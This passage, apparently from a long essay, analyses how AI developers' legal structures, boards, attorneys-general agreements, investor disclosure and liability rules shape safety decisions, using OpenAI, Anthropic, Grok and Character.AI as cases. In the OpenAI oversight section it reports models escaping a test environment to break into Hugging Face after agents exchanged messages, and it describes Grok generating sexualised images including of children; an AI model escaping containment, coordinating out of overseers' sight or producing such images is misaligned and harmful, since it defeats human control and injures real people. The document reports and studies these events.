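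Shareholders have sometimes made directors answer for safety in court. In 2015, three people died after a listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company, and a shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety, even though the company's whole business was ice cream.

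Directors of an AI developer might face a similar suit if they never asked about dangerous models. They could protect themselves by setting up a reporting system and paying attention to it. They could then learn about a risk, decide it was worth taking and release the model, as long as they broke no law. Damages in such a suit normally go to the company, so the people who fell ill would get none.

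Securities law also makes a listed company answer for what it tells investors. If Tally announced that it tested every model for two months and then skipped the tests, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue. They would have no such claim if Tally had told them that it did no testing.

Some shareholders care about strangers but find it hard to act on that concern. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why using the work of economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price for a careful developer and plans to cut its testing. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the cuts, but she has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing to sell is worth an average of 50 cents to her. She therefore sells,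 as do thousands of other shareholders who feel the same way.

Directors who fear such a bid will make the cuts themselves to keep the share price up, which Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". The fifth premise is therefore fairly convincing about returns, but on safety, shareholders reliably punish only harm that costs the company money.

### Directors who answer to everyone

The obvious remedy is to give directors duties to other people too. In 1932, E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard proposed that managers should serve workers, customers and the public as well as shareholders. Adolf Berle of Columbia replied that lawyers shouldn't give up the duty to shareholders until they could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". He feared that managers who no longer answered to shareholders would answer to nobody and have almost absolute power, though he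 did not think shareholders were especially deserving.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita updated Berle's worry in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). In 2019, the heads of more than 180 large American companies had signed a statement promising to serve all their stakeholders, meaning everyone their companies affect. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved this promise. Only one of the 48 that replied said yes, which suggests that the signatories weren't planning to change much. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that directors who must answer to all stakeholders are in practice less accountable to anyone. They also fear that such promises make lawmakers less likely to pass rules that would protect the public.

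The difficulty of holding directors to account is a strong objection to the public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance several interests, but as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, the people whom the company affects have no right to sue, and courts defer to the directors when shareholders sue. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests if they own 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of stock. A group worried about safety could buy that much of Anthropic, but it would then have to persuade a judge that no sensible person would have made the directors' choice.

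In May 2025, Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that in more than ten years there had been no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to enforce a PBC's public benefit. He was speaking in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*.

Berle's objection is weaker against a nonprofit, because its directors serve one purpose and an attorney general can take them to court if they neglect it. This is at least an attempt at the enforceable scheme he asked for, although the purpose may be vague and the attorney general may not have time to enforce it.

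### The dismissal of Sam Altman

People who distrust the profit motive usually want directors bound to a mission to have the kind of power that OpenAI's nonprofit board had. In November 2023, three of the board's six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

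On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They did not need anyone's permission, and Microsoft heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

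The directors gave way late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the events. The firm found that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, and that his conduct had not made the dismissal necessary.

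OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over his honesty, but the dismissal lasted only a few days. The directors then had to answer to OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, although neither had a legal say in the decision. Many employees owned equity, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for people such as staff and suppliers who have a large stake in a startup's future profits. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, who can do little more than vote, sue or sell, but not from researchers who could take their knowledge elsewhere or from Microsoft, which had the money and computers to employ them.

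Money was probably not the employees' only reason. Many liked Altman, and the directors had given them almost no information to judge the decision by. A former director later said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", but the board had not made that case to the staff when it needed their support. Some people might see the revolt as a useful check on four directors who had used great power without explaining themselves.

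The episode is poor evidence that a for-profit board would do better. If the directors of an ordinary company had dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff could have made the same threat. An ordinary board would also have been less likely to dismiss Altman, since he had made the company much more valuable.

### What legal control is worth

Weiss thinks that law reformers pay too much attention to formal powers such as board seats and vetoes, since those who supply a startup's money, computing power or knowledge can sway its board without having such powers. He also distinguishes between directors who have conflicting interests and directors who don't know enough. Choosing people without a financial interest helps with the first problem but can make the second one worse, because an outsider with no stock may sincerely want a model to be safe but miss a danger that the founder would have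 recognised.

Weiss also doubts that safety-minded directors need much protection from shareholders. The law already gives directors some freedom, and companies can ask investors to sign agreements not to sue, which courts have upheld. Silicon Valley investors also avoid suing because they worry about their reputations. This is a problem for the fifth premise, because the right to sue does little to hold anyone accountable if investors in private companies hardly ever use it.

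Not For Private Gain (2025), the open letter against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, valued formal control much more highly. The nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI had directors who owed a duty to the public, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce that duty even if OpenAI never made a profit. The plan would have given control to a public benefit corporation. The letter warned that shareholders would then be the only outsiders able to sue over how the company balanced profit against the public interest, and that they had a strong financial reason to want more weight given to profit.

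OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and promised that the nonprofit would keep control, but Whitmer was not satisfied. The nonprofit managed the existing business directly, so it could stop the release of a dangerous model. If it could only elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, it would have to hope that they stopped the release. Those directors, and any replacements the nonprofit chose, would have a legal duty to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the attorneys general could also lose their power to make the business follow the mission.

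Weiss and Whitmer disagree less than they seem to. Weiss is right that the law *allows* an ordinary company's directors to spend a lot on safety, but Whitmer wanted somebody to be able to *make* them do it. The public needs such an enforcer only when directors don't already want to be careful, and Weiss would add that the enforcer also needs enough information and leverage to succeed.

An attorney general does at least have some leverage. When a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, OpenAI answered him within weeks. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions". The company might have ignored the petitioners if they had written to it directly, but ignoring an official who might block its restructuring was too risky.

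Donors had no comparable power. They had given OpenAI more than $130 million, but by 2025 it could easily do without new gifts. Usually only the attorney general and a nonprofit's own directors can sue to enforce the directors' duties. Musk, once one of OpenAI's largest donors, did get a case to trial, but lost because he had sued too late.

### The October 2025 conditions

Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, agreed not to oppose the restructuring if certain conditions were met. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions in the most detail. Its most important clause addresses Whitmer's complaint about balancing: on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns or anything else. OpenAI had to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, the legal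 document that creates the company and sets its basic rules.

The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety. The committee can order extra precautions or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its members.

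These conditions are much stricter than a PBC's ordinary duties. If Tally were under the same rule, its directors could not defend the early release by pointing to $200 million in sales for shareholders. But the mission is broad enough to justify many decisions, and the directors could still argue that the money would pay for research that serves humanity.

The rule also applies only to safety and security, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions fall under those terms. Halting a model for fear of an attack clearly does, but moving half of the computers used for testing to paying customers could count as either a safety decision or a budget decision. If the directors call it a budget decision, they can consider shareholders' interests again.

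California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking a condition. Members of the public can complain to the attorney general, but the memorandum gives them no right to sue.

Much of the memorandum is about keeping the attorney general informed. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. These terms partly solve the problem of a distant official learning about a decision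 too late.

But an attorney general serves a whole state and has interests besides safety. The first commitment in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and the introduction praises the company's thousands of jobs and its contribution to the state's economy. An attorney general who wants OpenAI to stay in California may hesitate to be strict with it.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

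Accountability inside OpenAI depends on the nonprofit directors' willingness to overrule the company's directors, but most of them are the same people. When the restructuring took effect, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have had to remove themselves from that board to dismiss it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had recognized the problem of directors serving on both boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. California's memorandum has the same condition and also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training about their duties to each.

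After ten months, OpenAI still had only Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of how well OpenAI was keeping the conditions, notes that OpenAI had meanwhile appointed new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

In September 2026, shortly before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he counts as the second separate director. His expertise partly answers Weiss's worry that outsiders know too little. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, but he now stays out of all model evaluations and anything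 to do with OpenAI there, so his appointment may have strengthened OpenAI's oversight while depriving the government of some of his expertise.

Two independent directors can warn of a problem, but the others can outvote them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes research on foundation-owned companies, which suggests that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps stop the profit motive from taking over. OpenAI now has only a little of this distance.

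Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably a failed attempt to do so. Kolter's later testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is better evidence against Weissman's claim. He said the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted.

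Not For Private Gain describes this as encouraging, but outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A three-day delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than a three-month delay that let a rival get ahead.

They know even less about the committee's part in the most serious incident since the restructuring. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, when they noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but the company has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff to oversee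 the company. The committee can halt a release, but it can't use that power to prevent an accident during testing if nobody tells it about the warning signs.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic was never a charity, so it made no agreement with attorneys general about its structure. Its shareholders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to hold its directors accountable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the trust exists to help ensure that the company responsibly balances investors' returns against its public benefit.

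The company also states there that it is a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, a status that exempts a company from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission. It can't make everyday decisions for the directors or managers. If it disagrees with the directors, it has to go to the trouble of removing them, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

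Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic does not fully maximise profits, but he thinks the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

Telling investors all this before they buy is useful both legally and morally. Easterbrook and Fischel would have pointed out that if Anthropic later delays a profitable model, shareholders can't easily complain that the company misled them. The warning protects directors who choose to be cautious, but it doesn't help anyone punish those who aren't.

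Going public makes a company more open in general. Gadinis expects "a lot more information" about Anthropic, because many people will ask questions and the company will want investors to trust it. He thinks this openness could do as much good as the special features of the company's structure. Investors may well ask about safety, since an accident could lead to lawsuits, new regulations and lost customers.

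However, a listed company mainly has to disclose what could affect its investors. Suppose criminals used one of Anthropic's models to steal $100 million from thousands of small shops around the world, and none of the shops could prove which model was responsible. The loss would be terrible for many of the owners, but it would be only about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The company might never have to pay any of it, so investors could reasonably be indifferent to whether it disclosed the theft.

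Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for treating AI's risks as possible costs to Anthropic. The risk section takes up about 30 percent of the document and covers rogue AI agents, lost jobs and catastrophes. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of 103 harms and risks from AI, found that the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow, as when doctors come to depend on an algorithm.

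Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". The risk of litigation gives a listed company a reason to say less about AI's dangers, or at least to have lawyers word its statements, so listing on a stock exchange can reduce openness as well as increase it.

Public benefit corporations have to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti complains that in these reports Anthropic describes its efforts more than its results, and proposes that it also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else. The statement would give outsiders better information than a prospectus does, but holding the company accountable would also require someone with the power to act on that information.

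### Who watches the mission directors

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has criticised giving this power to mission directors, citing the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as one example. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to a separate board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever in protest, and Ben & Jerry's and Unilever ended up in court after Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company. The board's members could pursue the mission as they saw it, while Unilever's shareholders bore much of the cost.

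An AI developer's mission directors might block a safe and useful medical model for two years because they misunderstood a test or enjoyed being seen as strict. They would lose no money, and patients and shareholders might have no way to remove them. If nobody can discipline the directors, the developer has moved the accountability problem to them.

Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper in which Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's power. This would protect investors from foolish trustees, but it would also let them get rid of trustees who had done their job well by stopping something profitable and dangerous. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. They may know more about safety than investors, but they own a lot of stock.

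Anthropic's trust has a related weakness. It serves a purpose, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for neglecting them, as a family's children could in an ordinary trust. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money by being too strict, but they are much less likely to sue trustees who let the company make money by risking other people's safety.

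OpenAI's nonprofit directors are easier to hold to account in this respect, because a public official can take them to court for being too lax. Fried worries more about how long that will last. He told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 conditions because its structure was making it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". The attorneys general could refuse, but one of America's most valuable companies would be telling them that its future depended on their consent.

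## How profit can distort safety decisions, and whether liability corrects it

A developer with honest directors, a clear profit motive and watchful shareholders may still take too much risk, because strangers bear much of the harm, staff earn rewards for results that are easy to measure, and a rival may overtake any developer that waits. A nonprofit can face the same pressures, especially if it needs investors' money. Supporters of profit reply that courts and lawmakers can easily steer a company that seeks profit by making harmful decisions expensive.

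### Harm that falls on strangers

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside an organisation and doesn't appear in its accounts. If thieves use a developer's voice model to impersonate grandchildren and steal their grandparents' savings, the developer keeps the thieves' subscription fees and the grandparents bear the loss.

How far profit distorts a safety decision depends on what shares of a model's benefits and harms reach the developer. Suppose the developer collects 20 percent of the benefits through sales and pays for 5 percent of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers. It would profit from releasing a model that did almost four times as much harm as good. With the shares reversed, it would hold back a model that did almost four times as much good as harm. A developer that gave away medical advice and had to pay for every mistake might be in that position.

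Nobody knows these shares for a real model, but customers pay the developer directly, while a victim has to discover that a model was involved, work out whose it was and prove it in court. When victims can't do that, the developer's share of the harm is close to zero, and even a little revenue makes the release profitable.

### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Profit can also distort decisions inside the company. An engineer who speeds up a release can show her manager the result. If she instead spends a month testing a model for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of and finds none, her manager can't tell whether the model is safe or she didn't look very hard.

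Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides her attention between several tasks and finds effort equally hard on all of them. A bonus for one task therefore draws her attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the less the employer should reward the measurable one. A fixed wage may even be best, as long as employees will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

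Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the test answers to improve her own performance rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI developer could follow this advice by paying its product team for sales and its safety testers a fixed salary. It could also use rules instead of rewards, such as forbidding any release until the testers have had two months with the model. But if the company pays everyone in stock, its testers have a financial interest in revenue even if their jobs are separate from sales.

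The model is about employees, but directors are in a similar position when investors judge a company by its quarterly revenue, or when donors judge a nonprofit by how many papers it publishes. A nonprofit can't give its staff shares in itself, which removes the largest reward of this kind, but it can still pay bonuses for the wrong things.

### Racing a rival

Directors who care about strangers and pay their testers sensibly may still take too few safety precautions if they fear that a competitor will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

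Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

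Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ* on average. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

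When *μ* is 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0 percent | 60 percent |

Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams with full enmity learn exactly how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader takes more risk when its rival is close behind. This counts against the assumption that clearer decisions are safer, though the teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities, not their motives.

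The model leaves out a lot, including that real developers release many systems and can regain a lost lead. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. But some developers recognize the basic pressure, and their safety frameworks allow looser precautions if a rival goes ahead without them.

The model doesn't depend on money, because its payoffs measure whatever each team cares about. A company has high enmity if the winner will take the whole market, and lower enmity if several companies can prosper, as SpaceX and Anthropic both do from their computing deal. A mission-led team has almost no enmity if it wants humanity to benefit and doesn't mind who gets the credit, but its enmity may be higher than any company's if it believes its rivals would misuse the technology. If Cowen is right that the heads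 of the leading developers each want their own company to win for the world's sake, a mission could make this race worse.

### What a nonprofit could avoid

A nonprofit that builds the most advanced models would face the full pressure of the race. It would have some protection from the other two pressures, since its directors are supposed to count harm to strangers and its staff own no shares. That protection weakens when it needs capital. Suppose Beacon, the imaginary nonprofit, has to borrow $10 billion for chips from a lender that requires it to release its next model by June. Beacon pays no dividends, but a lender that doesn't bear the harm to strangers now influences its decision.

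OpenAI was in a similar position when it turned to investors in 2019. A nonprofit that only tests other developers' models, or does research on small ones, needs far less capital and can work more slowly. Competing at the frontier may therefore expose an organisation to more pressure than its legal form does.

### Making harm expensive

If profit leads a company to ignore harm to strangers, lawmakers can make it pay for that harm. Tally, the imaginary profit-seeking company, released its flawed model because waiting would have cost $200 million in sales, while its expected legal bill was only $40 million, a tenth of the expected damage. If the law made it pay for more than half of any damage, the expected bill would be over $200 million and Tally would wait, even if its directors cared no more about strangers than before. If its rivals faced the same law, they would also have a reason to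 wait, so Tally would lose less by being careful.

Beacon might be harder to influence through liability, because directors who believe that humanity depends on their lead could decide that even a $400 million bill was worth paying. Profit-seekers would respond more readily to liability, which is an advantage of the profit motive that doesn't depend on their being honest or wise.

Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, connects this idea to the argument about clarity by comparing two ways to treat AI developers. One is to assume that they maximise profit, make them pay for the harm they cause or insure against it, and subsidise innovation separately if the public wants more of it. The other is to see them as working in the public interest and spare them expensive liability, since they don't collect all the value they create. But the second approach lets a company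 "plead mission to dodge liability".

Suppose a government exempts a developer from $3 billion a year in insurance premiums because its work may cure diseases. The exemption is in effect a subsidy that appears in no budget and grows with the danger of the developer's models. If the government paid the subsidy openly, it would appear in the accounts, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce its premiums. American courts used to protect many charities from negligence claims, so it is reasonable to worry that a good cause could become an excuse.

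Nottingham presents this as the best case for one side, but she has doubts about it. She thinks public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic are at most profit-maximisers constrained by a mission. She also estimates that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the research towards superintelligence, and that many of them wouldn't just join the company that paid most. Higher costs may therefore affect AI developers less predictably than they would a cement maker.

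Her argument also works if developers don't maximise profit. Lawmakers could impose the same liability on Tally and Beacon without considering either one's mission. They would then have clear, separate figures for the harm and the subsidy, whatever the developers wanted.

### Grok's images

In 2026, some advocates of for-profit safety work claimed that lawsuits, fines and nervous investors already do more than ethics to make AI companies careful. They compared AI to cybersecurity, where costly break-ins created a market for protection and made companies such as CrowdStrike rich. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a business that buys security software is partly protecting itself. It has much less reason to buy protection for strangers unless it has to pay when they are hurt.

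xAI's chatbot Grok is one of their examples. In late December 2025, Grok began to answer requests on the social network X for sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them showing children. xAI first answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". It later limited image generation to paying subscribers, and it announced technical barriers after California's attorney general opened an investigation.

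The order of events fits the claim that outside pressure works, but the pressure came late. Users had been getting Grok to undress people in photographs since at least May 2025, about seven months before the flood of images. The people in the pictures mostly weren't xAI's paying customers, so their distress had little effect on the company until officials became involved. Charging for the feature may have reduced the number of images, but it also let xAI earn money from those that remained.

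Still, liability could handle this kind of harm fairly well. The millions of images were public, and everyone knew which company's model had made them. Courts could set damages for each one, and xAI could work out how much it would save by blocking them.

### What Character.AI changed, and who gets paid

Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, is a harder case. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families brought similar suits. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company then added pop-up messages directing users to mental health resources. In October 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, the company announced that people under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations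 with its chatbots. In January 2026, it agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's.

The lawsuits probably made the company more careful. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's restriction on minors covered only users it correctly identified as minors, that people could get around it, and that a new owner could drop it at any time because it was voluntary. Several states had tried to negotiate binding terms but hadn't reached agreement when the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

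Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability punishes dangerous products, because the company would have been losing money anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's statement to the court, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company named possible legal costs as a contributing cause. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt.

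The case is better evidence about compensation. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, enough to cover a great many claims, but by December 2026 the company had found buyers for much less. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid for the platform as more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney's bid for a licence and some legal claims as $20 million. The cash part of the platform bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two deals would therefore bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before lawyers and advisers are paid. Families with unpaid claims may have to share what is left with suppliers and other creditors.

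They also can't expect much from the new owner. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told creditors it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The platform's buyer signed a contract in November, when its offer was only $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract requires a court order clearing the buyer of liability for users' earlier conversations. The contract also doesn't commit the buyer to any safety rules after the sale. The company has since said the buyer will maintain its safety standards and won't receive the accounts of users under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

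Victims can sometimes seek compensation from a company richer than the developer. Google, which had rehired both of Character.AI's founders, was part of the January settlement. If it hadn't been, families who won in court might have been left with a claim against a company that was running out of money.

Developers with a mission can also face liability. Families brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT while a nonprofit controlled the company. For harms like these, a developer's ability to pay may matter more than whether it is a nonprofit. A company with $30 billion in revenue can pay thousands of claims and still be in business to change its product afterwards.

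### When the harm is larger than the company

A catastrophe could cost more than even the richest developer owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay all they owe "judgement-proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens liability as a deterrent. A person with $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 court award than from a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. Shavell imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company might build the plant, and skimp on its safety, because it can't lose more than $100 million.

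AI developers are much larger, but so are the disasters that people fear. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that could cause $10 trillion of harm. For $5 billion, it could take a precaution that lowers the chance of this harm by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society 0.1 percent of $10 trillion, or $10 billion on average, which is twice its price. But the firm can't lose more than its own value, so the precaution would save it at most 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. A firm that maximises profit will therefore refuse to spend the $5 billion, even if the law makes it liable for all of the harm.

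This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that the incentive is stronger under a negligence rule, which frees a firm from liability if it took proper care. Suppose the $5 billion precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and courts would treat leaving it out as negligent. A firm that leaves it out faces a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, or $10 billion on average. A firm that takes it pays only the $5 billion, even if disaster strikes, so it takes the precaution. If the chance without the precaution were only 0.3 percent, leaving it out would cost $3 billion on average, which is less than the precaution, so the firm would risk being found negligent. The rule also works only if judges know what proper care is, which is hard with a technology that nobody has built before.

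### Whether insurance would help

Compulsory insurance could make the firm take account of harm beyond its own value, because the premium would rise with the risk. The $5 billion precaution pays for itself only if at least $5 trillion is at stake, since 0.1 percent of $5 trillion is $5 billion. The firm's own assets provide $1 trillion of that, so the policy would have to cover the other $4 trillion, or the full $5 trillion if it also protected the firm's assets. No insurer could pay out close to either amount.

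The firm wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily either. In Shavell's smaller example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 award spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay, and only victims gain from that part of the coverage.

Insurers would also have to know whether the firm had taken the precaution. If they could check, they would charge less for the safer model, which would give the firm a reason to pay for the precaution. If they couldn't, the premium would be the same either way, and the firm would have less reason to take care than before because it would no longer fear losing its own assets. Shavell (2005) likewise concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't.

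Insurers know roughly what good brakes are worth because they have paid thousands of claims for car crashes, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. A reader who replied to Nottingham pointed out that even the largest insurers are wary of covering AI developers, because a single mistake by one developer could lead to claims from many customers at once.

### Other ways to steer a developer

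Another remedy Shavell considered was making shareholders or parent companies pay when a firm can't. An AI developer's largest backers are among the richest companies in the world, so this would put much more money at stake. If a $1 trillion developer had a $3 trillion parent that was fully liable, the precaution would be worth $4 billion to them together, still less than it costs. Backers who knew they might have to pay would also ask harder questions before a release.

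Courts could also impose large penalties for near misses, meaning smaller accidents with the same cause as a catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and the $5 billion precaution reduces both in proportion. The precaution lowers the chance of a near miss by 10 percentage points, so a $50 billion penalty for each one, which the firm could pay, would make the precaution worth $5 billion to the firm. But such a penalty would also give the firm a strong reason to hide near misses, so somebody would need the power to inspect its records.

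Finally, a regulator could order the precaution. Shavell warned that this approach is limited by what the regulator knows, and that a firm which obeys every rule still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may build dangerous models too readily. The threat of prison could deter executives whose personal wealth is protected from the firm's creditors.

Not all of these remedies depend on the developer wanting money. A safety order binds Beacon as firmly as Tally, and Beacon's directors may fear prison just as much. The special advantage of profit is that lawmakers can influence a company by putting a price on harm. That advantage is greatest for harms like Grok's images, where they have plenty of cases to base the price on.

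## What other industries show about ownership and safety

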